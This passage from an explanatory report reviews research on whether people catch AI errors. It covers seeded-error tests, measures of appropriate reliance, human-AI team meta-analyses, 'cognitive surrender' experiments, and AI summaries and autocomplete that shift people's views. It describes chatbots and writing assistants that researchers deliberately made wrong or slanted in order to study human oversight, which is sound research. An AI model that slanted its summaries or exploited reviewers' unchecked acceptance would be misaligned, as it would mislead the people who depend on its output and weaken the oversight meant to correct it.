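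Their explanation for the effect of the label is less convincing. They attribute most of it to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more able, yet they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether the score was too harsh or too lenient. Teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may partly have been justifying what they had already done. In an interview with Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou said most of the teachers did not want to use AI for grading, and that distrust had not made them more vigilant.

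Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that trust ratings cannot show whether people followed the AI in the right cases. That is a reason not to measure judging with a questionnaire about trust. Such ratings do carry some information. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

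Seeded cases also have weaknesses. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, so a fair estimate for one person takes many cases. Reviewers who know about the test may look harder than usual. Most importantly, a seeded case tests only for the kind of error somebody thought to plant. An office that planted wrong dates and sums could conclude that the caseworker is careful and never learn that they miss doctors' letters.

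### What the reviewer would have decided alone

A catch rate also doesn't show how the reviewer reached a decision. Someone who accepts correct advice may have recognised that it was correct, reached the same answer independently, or clicked without looking. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the common definition of "appropriate reliance" as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong.

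Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, made this more exact by having people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. They count only the cases where the first decision and the advice differ, and calculate two shares:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
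- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

A perfect reviewer would score 1 on both shares. Someone who always switches scores 1 and 0, and someone who never switches scores 0 and 1. In yes-or-no tasks, the two shares therefore need to add up to more than 1 to show any ability to tell good advice from bad.

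Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the cases so that it was right in half of them. Without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer in 30% of cases when it was right (relative AI reliance) and kept their own in 72% when it was wrong (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched in 28% of cases when the AI was wrong, almost as often as when it was right, which suggests that they hardly distinguished good advice from bad. The researchers, however, read the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it, people switched in 39% of cases when it was right and 31% when it was wrong, which is some improvement.

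Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the common definition of overreliance confuses following an AI too often with following it in the wrong cases. In several experiments, people with an AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little. Yet most of their losses came from accepting its wrong recommendations, which the definition counts as overreliance.

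Guo and colleagues measure how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, then work out the best result an ideally rational person could get while following it equally often. They call the gap between that result and the best possible one reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too much or too little. They call the gap between that result and the real person's result discrimination loss, which comes from picking the wrong cases in which to follow the AI. Someone who misjudges how accurate the AI is may just need to be told, but this won't help someone who knows its accuracy and can't tell which cases it gets wrong.

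For estimates such as the size of an overpayment, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the AI's figure, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Like an override rate, an average weight doesn't show whether the person distinguishes good advice from bad. A caseworker who moves halfway toward every figure would average 0.5, and so would one who adopts the good figures entirely and ignores an equal number of bad ones. It is therefore better to calculate the weight separately for good and bad advice. The measure also becomes erratic when the two starting figures are close. If the caseworker's first estimate is £990, the AI's is £1,000 and the final figure is £1,020, the weight is 3.

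These measures are useful mainly in research. They all require a first answer, and asking for one may make people think harder. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested people without expertise in the task, and few followed how reliance develops over time. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance also exclude every case in which the person and the AI agree from the start, such as when a caseworker sees "six weeks late", thinks "stop the benefit" and then finds that the AI recommends the same. This omission matters because *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people looked less critically at an AI's reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion.

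### When deferring gives better results

If an AI is more accurate than its reviewers, and they can't tell which of its answers are wrong, their overrides will do more harm than good. A claimant presumably cares more about the right decision than about whether a person thought hard about it. *In Search of Verifiability* raises the question of whether an AI that outperforms people should be left to work alone.

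The best-known evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to pool results from different tasks. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

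Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together only 69%.

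In the same experiments, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without one, which is encouraging where a human has to make the decision. Whether review works therefore depends on its goal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding goals for oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and doing better together than the human or the AI could alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' main comparison tests only the last. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster, though a few dozen test cases are unlikely to include one.

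The experiments predate most of today's drafting and summarising tools, and they gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Where people got explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Where people got both, the combination did 0.30 better, although the data are also compatible with no benefit. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Caseworkers are badly placed to learn this way, because they may discover a mistake only if the claimant appeals, perhaps months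 later.

Experience and professional training do not guarantee a better result either. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, not too much, and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. In the 2023 version of the paper, which describes 227 radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless people can correct these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

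Newer evidence on language models is mixed. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only two suitable studies of diagnostic accuracy, and their combined results were compatible with anything from great harm to great benefit. Some studies also tested the AI alone, and clinicians using it did not always do better than it did. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), AI-assisted researchers were no better than unassisted ones at checking whether published social-science results could be reproduced, but they did better than teams that let the AI lead. Alone, the AI reproduced 37% of the results, which could be useful where nobody would otherwise check. Findings like these date quickly because they depend on e, which falls as models improve.

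The argument for deferring to the AI is therefore strong, but it applies to particular kinds of case more than to whole systems. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists performed better when given contextual information, which the AI did not have. An AI's errors may also be concentrated in certain kinds of case. Suppose that the improved AI's 20 errors all fall among 100 cases that include a doctor's letter. If B reviews all 1,000 cases, the office ends up with about 21 fewer correct decisions. If B reviews only those 100, catching errors at the same rate as before, B corrects 12 errors and makes about 3 correct decisions wrong, for a gain of 9. The office can do this only if it knows where the errors are, and finding out requires people who can decide some cases without the AI.

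It also needs an answer key. If the people who wrote the key thought that a late report always means stopping the benefit, the AI could score 99% while mishandling every claimant who had been in hospital. Deferring to the AI would then be the right choice by every measure so far.

### Testing a framing without an answer key

Many framings cannot be scored because reasonable people disagree about what a case is mainly about, but a paired-frame test can still measure how much a framing changes people's decisions. The test gives the same case to two comparable groups of reviewers, each with a different framing, and compares their decisions, much as Tversky and Kahneman did with the disease problem.

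For the late report, an office could write two accurate summaries containing the same facts, one opening with the missed deadline and the other with the hospital stay. It would randomly assign each caseworker one summary and give everyone the full file. If 70% of the first group stopped the benefit and 50% of the second did, the framing would have changed the share who stopped it by 20 percentage points. A third group could read a neutral rewording of the first summary, to check that the effect comes from the emphasis and not from any change of words.

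Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 90 people in each group. A smaller office could instead spread many cases across its staff, giving each person half of their cases under each kind of framing and never the same case twice. The results would be more reliable for the office as a whole than for any one person in it.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, used a related design with 372 Danish physicians, who made decisions about urinary tract infections before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. Some saw the signal presented as an AI's prediction, and others as the result of a common dipstick test with the same accuracy. This design changes only the apparent source of the information, whereas a paired-frame test of an AI summary has to vary what the summary emphasises.

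If the two groups decide differently, framing matters, but the difference does not show which framing is better. Finding no difference is also ambiguous, because both summaries might omit the same important fact, or the caseworkers might stop the benefit in every late case whatever they read. A reverse test can check whether they always stop the benefit by keeping the summary the same and changing the file. Half of the caseworkers would get a file with the hospital letter and half a file without it, and everyone would get the same summary, which does not mention a hospital. Caseworkers who judge should decide the same way when only the framing changes, but differently when an important fact in the file changes. Those who always stop the benefit would decide the same way in both tests.

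Neither test shows what people were thinking about. To find out, an office could ask reviewers to list the issues and options they see in a file, then show them the AI's account and ask for a second list. Suppose a caseworker first writes "late report", "good reason for delay?" and "employer statements disagree", and afterwards writes "late report" and "possible fraud". The AI's account may have contributed a useful suspicion of fraud, but the office should ask why the possible good reason and the disagreement disappeared. The caseworker may have checked and dismissed them, or just stopped thinking about them.

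People would have to read the file before writing their first list, and writing it could protect them from the AI's framing, which the second list is meant to detect. A comparison group that never sees the AI's account would show how much lists change on a second attempt without it. Somebody also has to decide whether "good reason for delay?" and "medical circumstances" count as the same issue, and an issue that both the caseworker and the AI miss won't appear on any list. Comparing lists across caseworkers may be more informative. If ten people begin with ten different lists and finish with nearly the same one, the AI's account has narrowed what the office considers, even if each person's list changed only a little.

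A sign that is easier to measure would be whether people open the underlying documents at all. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence said they relied less on the AI, while those who used its explanations said they relied on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who already doubted the AI may have been more inclined to look at the evidence. Caseworkers can also open a doctor's letter without reading it, and the measure would become much less useful once they knew that managers were counting clicks.

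## How often do people accept an AI's answer without checking it?

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of the respondents, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time. That could mean every answer or one in fifty, and people may remember the checks they made better than the ones they skipped. Researchers have therefore mostly used planted errors, as in seeded cases, to see how often people accept a wrong answer.

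### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. Psychologists often call quick, intuitive thinking System 1 and slower, deliberate reasoning System 2. Shaw and Nave add System 3, AI reasoning outside the brain, which can support or replace the other two. They call replacement "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output as one's own judgment with minimal scrutiny.

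The researchers registered their predictions in advance and ran three experiments. These included 1,372 people in total, counting a small online repeat of the first experiment. In Study 1, held in a university laboratory, 121 people worked on puzzles alone, while another 238 could consult ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

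People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to a chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they never consulted it. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

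The 79.8% exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Without the chatbot, people got more than half of the answers wrong, and its wrong answer was the one people already tend to give. Someone who arrived at 10 cents alone and then saw the chatbot give the same figure would count as having followed it. Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot is a better guide. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and people consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where its advice was wrong. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, wrong advice changed about 27 in every 100 of those answers from right to wrong (14.3 ÷ 0.528). By the same calculation, correct advice changed about 46 in every 100 from wrong to right.

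An easier task shows more clearly that people follow wrong AI advice on questions they would have got right alone. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified patterns of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for patterns that were 60% dark. People working alone misclassified 4% of those patterns. People with the AI misclassified 35%, or 32% if they had received information about its errors.

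### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's Study 2, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Participants could use a chatbot on every puzzle except one, chosen at random. On that puzzle, accuracy was 46.9% without the time limit and 32.6% with it. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the time limit lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. People with a time limit and a correct chatbot therefore did much better than people working alone without a limit, which is a fair reason to give such tools to busy staff. But people with the time limit followed 67.4% of the correct advice they asked for and 72.3% of the wrong advice, so there was no sign that they could tell good advice from bad.

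In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice and not just more suspicious of all advice.

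The money and feedback also made people better at the puzzles, but the extra overrides did not clearly reduce the damage from wrong AI answers. On the puzzle without AI, accuracy was 64.2% in the group with money and feedback and 42.4% in the control group. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was about 19 points lower in the first group, at 45.5%, and about 12 points lower in the control group, at 30.7%. These gaps are rough because each person had only one puzzle without AI. People who could solve more of the puzzles also had more correct answers to lose.

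Study 3 cannot separate the effects of money and feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback separately. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In earlier conversations, it had always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

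When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they sided with the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they sided with the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, which was not a reliable difference. Trust started high, did not grow as the helpful model performed well, and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

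Students in a pilot got 47% of the questions right, about what guessing would get, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against. An experienced caseworker would know more, but would rarely get the feedback that taught these participants to distrust an adviser that was always wrong.

### Surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates a particular task, such as multiplication to a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning. A person who surrenders stops reasoning about the problem and adopts the AI's answer. Shaw told The Capitol Forum, in its *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), that offloading can turn into surrender. Someone who delegates coding to an AI and sees it do well may begin to rely on it in areas where it is less accurate.

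To estimate how common surrender and offloading are, Shaw and Nave looked at the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Across the three studies, people followed the wrong answer in 73.2% of these cases, which counted as surrender. In 19.7%, they rejected it and answered correctly (offloading), and in 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong (a "failed override"). With money and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9% and offloading rose to 37.1%. Under time pressure, offloading fell to 6.2%.

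These labels are inferences from people's final answers, since nobody observed whether they checked the chatbot's work. Someone who spent two minutes verifying the chatbot's arithmetic but made the same mistake counts as surrendering, and someone who ignored its answer and solved the puzzle alone counts as offloading. When the chatbot was right, the method cannot distinguish surrendering from offloading. The 73.2% is best read as the share of wrong answers that people didn't catch after asking the chatbot, though some of those people probably did think about the answer.

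People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers, while people who trusted AI more were more likely to. This gives some support to the idea that thinking matters, but these are correlations. People who are good at puzzles would reject wrong answers more often even if everyone checked equally carefully.

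### Saying "I don't know"

The puzzle experiments did not measure whether people who are unsure decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants received six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

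People in some groups gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Study | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b, stored AI answers on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2, stored AI answers on request | No | 17% | 1% |
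| 2, stored AI answers on request | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3, stored AI answers on request | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3, stored AI answers on request | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4, AI answer shown unasked | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4, AI answer shown unasked | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Study 4 most resembles the benefits office, because the AI's answer appeared beside every question whether people wanted it or not. People answered "I don't know" as rarely as in Study 3, where they had to ask for the advice.

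With no money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. They also answered more questions with AI, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as supplying answers to questions people would otherwise have skipped. Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without stakes, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 for people working alone and 75.9 for those with AI.

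Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people answer "I don't know" more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. None of the three studies that tested for this weakening found it. Stakes slightly raised the share of "I don't know" answers in some comparisons, by similar amounts with and without AI. But they did make people rely less on the advice. In Study 3, people with money at stake asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and got 16% right instead of 11%.

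Even after that improvement, they did far worse than the people without AI. People with AI got 76% of their answers wrong, so at those rates each would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for a person without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That is true of the results, but the participants did not know that the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail. Under the payment rule, answering pays whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. With money at stake, people who had AI in Study 2 reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense given what they believed, although that belief was mistaken. People without AI reported an average of 37.7 and still declined only 21% of the questions, which suggests that they guessed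 too often. Their rate of "I don't know" is therefore useful for comparison, but not as a standard of good judgment.

The model's weakness at this task also matters. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI is usually right. If they did, much of the change would be an improvement, because people would be correctly answering questions they couldn't have answered alone.

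### What expertise protects against

The participants in most of these experiments were students or members of the public. The classic experiment on experts is a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard breast-imaging scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

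When the AI's suggestion was correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists rated 79.7%, 81.3% and 82.3% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, they rated 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correctly. Experience therefore made a difference mainly when the suggestion was wrong, and a hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right would hardly see it. The drops in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions combine the help from the former with the harm from the latter, so they overstate how much worse the radiologists did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone.

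In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The AI's errors here were omissions, so the readers had no bad suggestion to reject.

Other studies have also found that expertise helps. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviews studies in which experts, and people with more confidence in their own ability, were less likely to follow wrong advice. In some of these studies, wrong advice also made people less confident in their decisions, unlike in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

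Knowing about AI is a different kind of expertise, and the evidence that it protects people is weaker. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that people using AI generally overestimated their performance, and that those with higher AI literacy were more overconfident.

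Some of this unchecked acceptance has little to do with AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found that people followed language models more than human advisers (83% versus 65%), but the human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less well.

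### From experiments to ordinary use

None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary use, because the researchers decided how often the AI would be wrong. Shaw and Nave made it wrong about half the time, and access to it still helped slightly overall. Averaging the puzzles with correct and wrong advice in Study 1 gives an accuracy of about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be about 67%. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Nave told The Capitol Forum that it makes sense when the AI is right. However, people have to decide whether to surrender before they know whether the AI is right.

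People might behave differently when errors are rare. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) found that face-matching performance dropped steeply when the AI was wrong, and suggests that participants may agree more readily because their mistakes have no consequences. Ordinary users with more to lose might check more. But people also have few chances to learn to doubt an AI that is nearly always right. Dratsch and colleagues tried to build trust with ten correct suggestions, whereas a caseworker might see hundreds before the first serious error. Experiments with many planted errors could therefore overestimate how many wrong answers people accept in total but underestimate the chance that they accept any particular one.

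Breast screening shows how much depends on the AI's accuracy. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, also covered by Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. It also cut the reading workload by 44%, and cancers found between screenings were no more common. The Dratsch experiment indicates that radiologists can be vulnerable to wrong suggestions, but they can still do better with a good system. The trial measured patient outcomes and did not measure how carefully radiologists checked the AI's suggestions.

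People also sometimes follow an AI too little. In a trial with 50 physicians that Sánchez describes, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done better if they had accepted its answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that could consult two AIs. AI misled the teams in 1.7% of cases when their first answer was right, and they missed 3.9% of the opportunities for it to help. But when one of the AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed 64.5% of those opportunities.

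The quiz teams started with their own answers, which may explain why the AI so rarely misled them. Similarly, in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), people who had already made their own decision viewed contradictory advice with considerable scepticism. The two studies suggest that people are most likely to accept an AI's answer without checking it when they see it before forming their own, though no single experiment here compares all these settings.

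There is little direct evidence from everyday settings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) notes that few studies have observed whether consumers doubt or check what a company's AI tells them. Researchers usually infer checking from whether people followed the advice, as Shaw and Nave did. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) interprets large-scale data on students' maths work as evidence of surrender outside the laboratory, but this is also inferred from results.

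The caseworker in the benefits office faces several of the conditions under which people accept wrong answers. The recommendation appears unasked, before the caseworker has formed a view, time is short, and feedback comes late or never. Unlike most participants in the experiments, the caseworker has training and will have to answer for the decision. Based on the experiments, the caseworker would probably still accept wrong recommendations often, but to find out how often, the office would need to plant some among its own cases.

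## Do AI summaries and suggested wording change what people conclude?

In most of the experiments on unchecked answers, the AI was wrong and a careful person could have found out. Slanted presentation is harder to catch, because every sentence may be true. Suppose one of the employer statements in the claimant's file reads: "The claimant worked 14 shifts in March, and we paid them on 28 March. A payroll fault delayed their payslip by two weeks. They rang twice to ask for it." An AI system could accurately shorten this to either of two sentences:

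- The claimant worked 14 shifts in March and received the pay on 28 March.
- The employer sent the payslip two weeks late, although the claimant rang twice to ask for it.

The first makes it look as if the claimant knew what they had earned and kept quiet, while the second describes someone who was trying to get the figures. This slant comes from omission, but the order of the facts can also slant a summary that keeps them all. "The payslip came late, but the claimant had the money on 28 March" counts against the claimant, and swapping the two halves counts in their favour. A change of tone could have a similar effect, for example if "rang twice" became "complained twice". A summary can also overgeneralise, for example by turning one payroll fault into "the employer's payroll is unreliable". Someone who checked the summary against the statement sentence by sentence would catch that claim,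 because it goes beyond the statement, but would miss the omissions and the reordering. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Peters and Chin-Yee in which language models tended to exaggerate and overgeneralise when summarising scientific papers.

### How often summaries change the tone

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often ordinary models change the tone of a text when they summarise it. Nobody had told these models to slant anything. They summarised 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon product reviews, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The measure is the share of summaries whose label differs from that of their source:

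φ = (summaries with a different label from their source) / (all summaries)

Across six models and both kinds of text, φ averaged 26.42%, ranging from 14.5% for Llama-3-8B on reviews to 45.9% for Qwen3-4B on interviews.

Few of these changes were reversals. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks down the results for four of the models. Their summaries switched between positive and negative for at most 0.8% of interviews and 4% of reviews. Most changes were to or from neutral. With reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so the models toned down praise more often than they added it.

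Some of these changes may be labelling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries independently, up to 15% of pairs would get different labels even if no summary changed the tone. Three of the models had a rate of about 15% on reviews. The true share of false changes should be lower, because GPT-4o-mini probably makes similar mistakes on a text and its summary, and these would cancel out. Still, the 26% figure is likely somewhat too high as a measure of changed tone.

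This figure underestimates changes in framing because it detects only tone. The employer statement and both of its summaries would probably all count as neutral, giving a φ of zero. Alessa and colleagues have a second measure that comes closer to detecting omission. They divided each source into thirds and scored how similar each third was in meaning to the summary. In about 10% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. Such a summary might miss a doctor's letter halfway through a file.

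A peer reviewer objected that the study had no human summarisers for comparison, so nobody could tell whether the models were worse than people. Alessa and colleagues agreed, but replied that companies use models at a scale where human summaries aren't feasible, so what matters is whether the models' bias is acceptable. That is a fair reply for Amazon, but in a benefits office the alternative to a summary is a caseworker who reads the file, so the comparison would be worth making there. The models were also mostly small, and the only closed one was GPT-3.5-turbo, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems in use now.

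### What readers do with a changed summary

The final version of the paper adds a test on people. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The paper's abstract describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%. Summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

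The researchers chose examples in which the framing had changed a lot, from negative or neutral to positive. Among the four models with a published breakdown, only about 4% of review summaries changed in that direction. If all of those had the full 32-point effect, AI summaries would raise purchases by about 1.3 percentage points across all reviews (0.04 × 32). The more common changes from positive to neutral might cancel that out. So the test shows that a badly changed summary can mislead its reader, but not that ordinary summaries make people buy much more overall.

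Two larger experiments used summaries that researchers had deliberately slanted. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) took Amazon's AI summaries for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, and rewrote each one by hand into a positive and a negative version covering the same features. The 278 participants rated each product after reading its description, then again after the AI summary and after four customer reviews. Half read the summary before the reviews, and the rest read the reviews first.

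On average, the summary moved people's attitudes 0.64 points in its own direction on a five-point scale. The effect was larger when the summary was negative and when people saw it before the reviews. In the researchers' statistical model, a negative summary moved attitudes by about 1.5 points if people saw it before the reviews and 0.6 if they saw it afterwards. A positive summary moved them by 0.3 and 0.2 points, respectively. People may have started with favorable attitudes because product descriptions are written to sell, which would leave less room for a positive summary to raise them.

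Anchoring is one explanation for the effect of order. Another is that people who had already read the reviews had less left to learn from a summary. But the reviews moved people about as much whether they read them first or second, so having less left to learn can't be the whole explanation. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, the reviews moved ratings about twice as far as the summary. This is encouraging for a caseworker who opens the file after reading the summary, although four short reviews are much easier to take in than 4,000 words. Participants also ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even in conditions where the summaries moved them more.

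Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and some had none. Each kind of summary moved attitudes toward its side by a modest amount, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summaries stressing harms clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

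The slant in both experiments was stronger and more consistent than it is likely to be in an ordinary tool, so the experiments are better evidence of how a slanted summary affects people than of how often people form a wrong impression.

### Wording that arrives while a person writes

An AI can also frame an issue by offering to finish someone's sentence. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). Participants wrote a short essay on a disputed question. Some of them saw suggested continuations from an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to favour one side.

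In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group received suggestions from GPT-3.5, phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A control group wrote unaided, and a third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

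The second experiment, with 1,097 people, used GPT-4 and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could see whether individuals changed their minds. The opinions of people who wrote with the biased assistant shifted toward its position, while those of the control group did not change.

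Few people noticed the AI assistant's influence. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of those with AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments.

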